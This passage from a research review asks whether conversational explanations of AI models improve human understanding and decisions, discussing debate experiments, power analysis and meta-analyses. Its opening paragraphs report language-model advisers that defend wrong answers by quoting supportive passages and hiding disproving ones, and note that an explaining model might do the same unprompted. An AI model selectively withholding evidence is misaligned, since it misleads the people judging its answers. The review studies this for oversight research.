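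There is very weak evidence that questions helped judges who had one adviser. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clearer with fixed transcripts (p = 0.001) than with live exchanges (p = 0.048). Debate accuracy was the same in both, so live consultancy may have done slightly better than fixed consultancy, but the difference could equally be noise. The comparison was between the judge's questions and those of a capable language model, so it shows that people gained little from asking their own, but the fixed consultancies might have gone worse if nobody had asked any questions.

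The judges' mistakes suggest why questioning did so little. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. The adviser quoted real passages that seemed to support its case and avoided those that would have disproved it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none could not tell whether the adviser was hiding it or none existed. The judge had simply been too trusting in only 14% of the failures.

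An opponent solves this problem because it has also read the story, and quoting the missing passage helps its case. Debate, like the deliberation designs, shows the user evidence against an answer. When judges still picked the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the model defending the right one had chosen poor quotations.

In further tests with language models as judges, the researchers made a single adviser more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to win approval. This made the judges less accurate. When both sides of a debate used the same method, the judges became more accurate.

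In another test, GPT-4-Turbo judged transcripts containing only quotations, only arguments, or both. It did best with only quotations and worst with only arguments. The researchers concluded that natural-language arguments make it easier to defend a wrong answer. The human judges seem to have sensed this, since 81% of those who gave feedback said they relied mostly on quotations. The conclusion also fits the X-ray result, where text misled people less when they also had a picture.

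Language-model judges also became more accurate as consultancies ran for more rounds, because advisers arguing for the wrong answer lost more persuasiveness than those arguing for the right one. The human judges had only three rounds, so longer questioning might have helped them too.

Explaining a classifier differs from defending an assigned answer. The adviser in a consultancy had read the whole story, so it had the evidence against its own answer and a reason to hide it. An explainer for a loan model normally has no reason to hide anything, but questioning it cannot reveal facts about the applicant that the model never had. Questioning was therefore more likely to expose errors in the consultancies, yet even there people gained no measurable benefit from asking the questions themselves.

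A language model that explains a loan recommendation can still end up in a position like the consultant's, because it too receives an answer it did not choose. If it tries to justify that answer, it may cite only the supporting facts, even without being told to deceive. But a loan officer can read the application form herself, while the judges saw only the passages an adviser had chosen to quote.

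## Why the studies disagree

The experiments disagree partly because they compared different things. Some compared a dialogue with a page that people had already read, and others compared it with a dashboard that had its own what-if controls. The table lists the main designs. "Forced" means that people had to use the explainer. The last column gives the result for the more interactive form, where "null" means no significant difference. The table omits the drone study because nobody has explained why its figures match those of the loan study.

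| Study | Baseline | Same information? | People | Use | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Fixed set of applicants | No | 199 in 5 groups | Free | Quiz on the model | Better |
| Liu and colleagues | Coloured features | No | 1,296 per task, in 6 groups | Free | Decision accuracy | Null |
| Slack and colleagues | Dashboard | Mostly | 58, each using both | Forced | Answers found with the tool open | Better |
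| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Page to reread | No | 120 in 2 groups | Forced | Picking the better classifier | Better |
| Mindlin and colleagues, 2024 | Full report | Yes | 107 in 2 groups | Free | Predicting the model | Better |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Page to reread | No | 60 in 3 groups | Forced | Picking the better classifier | Better |
| He and colleagues, button-driven chats | Dashboard with what-if tab | Yes | 306 in 5 groups | Forced | Reliance | Null |
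| He and colleagues, GPT-4 chat | Dashboard with what-if tab | Mostly | Same 306 | Forced | Reliance | Worse |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Written Q&A | Roughly | 42 in 2 groups | Free | Quizzes and predictions | Null |

Every "better" result in the table comes from a test of understanding or fact-finding, and the two studies that scored people's decisions about an AI's advice found no gain. The choice of measure therefore explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it, because Kruschel and colleagues also quizzed their participants on the model and found no difference.

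### Baselines that were already interactive

The dashboard in the loan experiment had a what-if tab, although Kruschel and colleagues describe it as static. No group saw only a fixed chart, so the experiment measured what conversation adds to an explanation that is already interactive. If trying out changes is what helps people, we should expect little difference between the dashboard and the chats, because both allowed it.

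Kruschel and colleagues' baseline was itself somewhat interactive, because people chose which written answers to read. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, used 15 minutes of rereading as their baseline, which almost any activity might have beaten.

The quality of the baseline matters as well. TalkToModel might have had a smaller lead over a dashboard with better-arranged tabs.

The label "interactive", like "static", covers different designs. In a 2022 insurance experiment by Bove and colleagues, the interactive part was little more than a sorted display of the relevant features. It raised participants' satisfaction but not their scores on a test of understanding. This result is weak evidence about sliders and even weaker evidence about chat. A single experiment comparing a fixed chart, a dashboard and a chat would show where any benefit begins, but none of the studies in the table included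 all three.

### More control or more information

When the interactive group also gets more information, as in the 2023 experiment with a human expert, a positive result is hard to interpret because the extra information could explain it. A null result becomes more convincing, as in Liu and colleagues' study, where the interactive display gave users extra information that should have helped them, but their decisions were no better.

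Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, argue that many earlier comparisons confused control with information in this way, and they tried to separate the two. They gave 64 engineering and other technical students half an hour to work out the rules of an artificial classifier. Its inputs had only letters for names, A to E, so nobody could guess from general knowledge which ones mattered. (A, B and C did. D and E were related to each other but had no effect on the outcome.)

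All the students could pick any of ten cases and press a button, as often as they liked, to see ten counterfactuals for it. In one group, the settings for generating them never changed. In another, the software changed the settings at random each time. The third group could use sliders to make a feature less likely to change or to keep it fixed.

| | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
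|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding (of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration score | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand score | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |

Students with the sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but learned no more and were more frustrated. They also rated their own understanding significantly lower. If interaction strengthens the illusion of explanatory depth, their ratings should have been higher. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the illusion was stronger in the group with fixed settings, perhaps because nothing on the screen showed those students what they didn't know.

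This design is useful because it holds study time and most of the available information constant. But it doesn't quite compare interactive with static explanations, because even the fixed group could keep asking for new counterfactuals. The students also scored well with either version, which left little room for improvement. With about 21 people in each group, the data are compatible with the sliders lowering scores by 1.2 points or raising them by 0.6.

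### Time, learning and tiredness

Interactive sessions nearly always take longer. In the loan experiment, GPT-4 users took 62 minutes, compared with 34 for dashboard users. Extra time can help people learn, but it can also tire them. A quiz taken after ten minutes with an admissions model probably reflects mostly the learning, while results from an hour of loan applications for a flat fee could well reflect the tiredness. The extra time may therefore have raised scores in one study and lowered them in another.

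Researchers can't correct for differences in time spent by comparing people who took equally long, because the interface affects how long people take. Someone who spends 50 minutes on a dashboard is unusually diligent, but 50 minutes is slightly quick for the GPT-4 chat, so matching people on time would mean comparing different kinds of people.

Setting the time in advance works better, provided that both groups have something worthwhile to do, such as extra examples for the static group. The loan experiment already contains a partial test for tiredness. Each person saw the ten applications in random order, so the AI's mistakes came early for some and late for others. If tiredness made GPT-4 users defer to the AI, their acceptance of wrong advice should have risen more over the session than dashboard users' did. He and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check this.

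### Forced and free use

When participants must use an explainer, a study measures the effect of using it, but when use is optional, it measures the effect of offering it, which also depends on how many people use it. That share varies widely between tasks. In *Beyond one-shot explanations*, a review of dialogue-based explanation, Mindlin, Beer and colleagues (2025) describe a treasure hunt with a robot in which fewer than a third of participants felt the need to ask for explanations. In a firefighting planning task, 32 out of 35 asked. Static explanations are easy to ignore too. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people often spent little time on explanations shown alongside the AI's answer, even though reading takes less effort than asking.

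Low use also makes an effect much harder to detect. Suppose a chat improves its users' scores by half a standard deviation (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average). If everyone uses the chat, an experiment needs about 63 people per group to have a good chance of finding the effect. If 30% use it, the average gain shrinks to 0.15 standard deviations and the experiment needs about 700 per group.

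Higher pay doesn't guarantee that people will use the help they are offered. Kruschel and colleagues offered a bonus of up to £8, compared with at most 50p in the loan experiment, but people still made only modest use of the help. Their null result therefore partly reflects how little people asked.

Requiring participants to use the explanations also has drawbacks. In the loan experiment, participants who did not want to read the two compulsory explanations could click twice and move on. Forced use also doesn't measure the effect of offering an optional chat, which a bank deciding whether to install one needs to know, and which includes the effect on staff who never open it. But forced use is the better test of whether conversation can teach people anything.

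### What a small study can detect

The power of an experiment is its chance of finding a significant difference when there really is one. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with the conventional 5% threshold for significance. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²,

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because d is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of people.

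| People per group | Experiment of about this size | Smallest difference with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Kruschel and colleagues; Kölmel and colleagues | 0.9 |
| 54 | Mindlin and colleagues, 2024 | 0.54 |
| 61 | He and colleagues | 0.5 |
| 216 | Liu and colleagues | 0.27 |
| 390 | None in the table of designs | 0.2 |

He et al. used a stricter threshold than 5%, which raises their figure to about 0.6. Accuracy in their experiment had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would mean roughly one more correct decision in every 45, which would matter to a bank that handles thousands of applications. An experiment with 21 people per group would miss a difference of this size about nine times in ten.

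A null result from a small study is therefore not evidence that two interfaces are equally good. Kruschel and colleagues come close to treating it as such when they predict, from the small effect they observed, that a much larger sample would change little. We can check this prediction with their published statistics, assuming that the 42 people were split evenly. The assistant's users scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on understanding and 0.19 higher on finding errors, but about 0.14 lower on the accuracy of their predictions. If those were the true differences, a study would need about 460 people per group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference in finding errors, about 690 for understanding, and about 780 for prediction accuracy. A much larger sample could therefore make these differences statistically significant even if the estimates stayed the same.

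The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for understanding runs from about 0.5 standard deviations in favour of the written answers to 0.8 in favour of the assistant. For predictions, the assistant could have reduced the average error by about 10 rentals or increased it by about 15, a wide range given that participants beat the model by only 21 rentals overall. Kruschel and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they say that the question remains open.

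Mindlin and colleagues' 2024 experiment and Kruschel and colleagues' understanding quiz produced statistically compatible results, although only one result was significant. In Mindlin and colleagues' experiment, a dialogue user had a 65% chance of outscoring a report reader, which corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.54 standard deviations if scores follow a bell curve. That difference is well inside the interval for Kruschel and colleagues' quiz, so the true effect could be the same in both.

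Small samples also exaggerate the effects that reach significance. With 20 people in each of two groups, as in the 2025 experiment on the EMCEE chatbot, a difference has to be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, every significant result would overstate it by a factor of two or more. A set of small studies will tend to include a few large effects and many null results, even if the true effect is modest and similar across studies.

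To show that two interfaces are equally good for practical purposes, researchers must decide beforehand on the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then rule out anything larger. With a limit of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, that takes about 430 people per group, and it works only if the true difference is close to zero. Of the null results here, Liu and colleagues' deserves the most weight, but even their groups were half that size.

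### What the reviews add

Pooling small studies is the usual remedy for low power, but no review discussed here pools comparisons of interactive with static explanations.

In *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 studies in which people had used interactive explanations, and sorted the techniques into those that let users select information, change something or hold a dialogue. They found that interactive explanations improved perceived usefulness and the joint performance of person and AI, but took longer. Results on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted. These findings are more favourable than those of the experiments on decisions in the table, but the paper is a scoping review, which describes what studies report without combining their results into an average effect. It also appeared before most of the dialogue experiments.

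Until recently, there was little evidence on dialogue. A February 2023 search by Mindlin, Beer and colleagues found 1,339 records, of which 15 met their criteria. Only one of the 15, the treasure hunt study, used an objective task to test whether explanations helped people, and it found no significant improvement. The others mostly explored how people used a system or asked what they thought of it, so much of the early enthusiasm for dialogue was based on whether people liked it.

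The largest pooled analysis, Haag's (2026) *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles to test whether explanations of any kind improve decisions. People who had an AI's prediction with an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people who saw only the prediction by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit came from the prediction.

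Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The advantage over the prediction alone was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure fell to 0.07 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). One warning sign was excluding more than 10% of participants. The loan experiment and Mindlin and colleagues' 2024 experiment would both have raised this concern, because they excluded far more than that.

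Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactuals or examples) and did not compare interactive with static versions. The analysis also left out studies in which the same person tried several kinds of support, and studies in which people had to predict the model's output, where dialogue has done best. Haag measured only how often people classified cases correctly, not RAIR, RSR or learning.

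Suppose interaction doubled the benefit of an explanation from Haag's estimate of 0.09 standard deviations to 0.18. An experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to detect that improvement over a static explanation, nine times as many as Liu and colleagues had. Experiments of the usual size can detect only a larger effect, which interaction may have.

### Who took part, and which language models they used

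Most of the participants were crowdworkers or students. In the loan experiment, He and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and did not require them to be loan officers. Kruschel and colleagues also used Prolific, but required a year of work experience and a job that involves making decisions, in fields such as marketing or operations. Their participants were professionals, but not in forecasting bicycle rentals, which was the task in the experiment.

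Expertise in machine learning and expertise in the subject affect different outcomes. Knowing about machine learning helps people read an explanation, although the specialists in the bird experiment still gained nothing from their controls. Knowing the subject helps people see that a prediction is wrong, and it may also help them ask better questions. Dialogue therefore has the best chance of reducing overreliance among subject experts, but none of the experiments in the table tested experts making decisions in their own field with advice that was sometimes wrong.

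The studies also disagree because they used different language models, most of them old. None of the 15 systems in Mindlin, Beer and colleagues' review generated free text. TalkToModel used a language model only to translate questions into commands. The loan chat ran on GPT-4, the deliberation experiment on GPT-3.5 and EMCEE on a version of LLaVA-1.5, all from 2023 or earlier. Kruschel and colleagues say only that they used "a pretrained OpenAI LLM", so readers of the paper can't tell how capable their assistant was.

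The EMCEE experiment compared two chatbots and showed that the choice of model matters. A current model would probably misunderstand fewer questions and make fewer mistakes about the explanation on the screen, which should help users' understanding. It might not reduce overreliance, because the political experiments suggest that a more capable model may also be more persuasive in conversation.

As of early October 2026, no large published experiment seems to have compared conversational with static explanations using one of this year's leading models, though a recent preprint may have. Barbu and colleagues' healthcare study used a recent but small model and had only five usable participants. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), language models that can process images explain XAI charts, but the study is about perceived understanding and perceived trust.

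Kruschel and colleagues are planning a full study that would fill some of these gaps. It would compare the assistant with written answers and with no help, vary the charts and the feedback separately, and use a model with a more realistic error rate. They also want to get people to use the assistant more. Whether the results are conclusive will depend on how many people they recruit.
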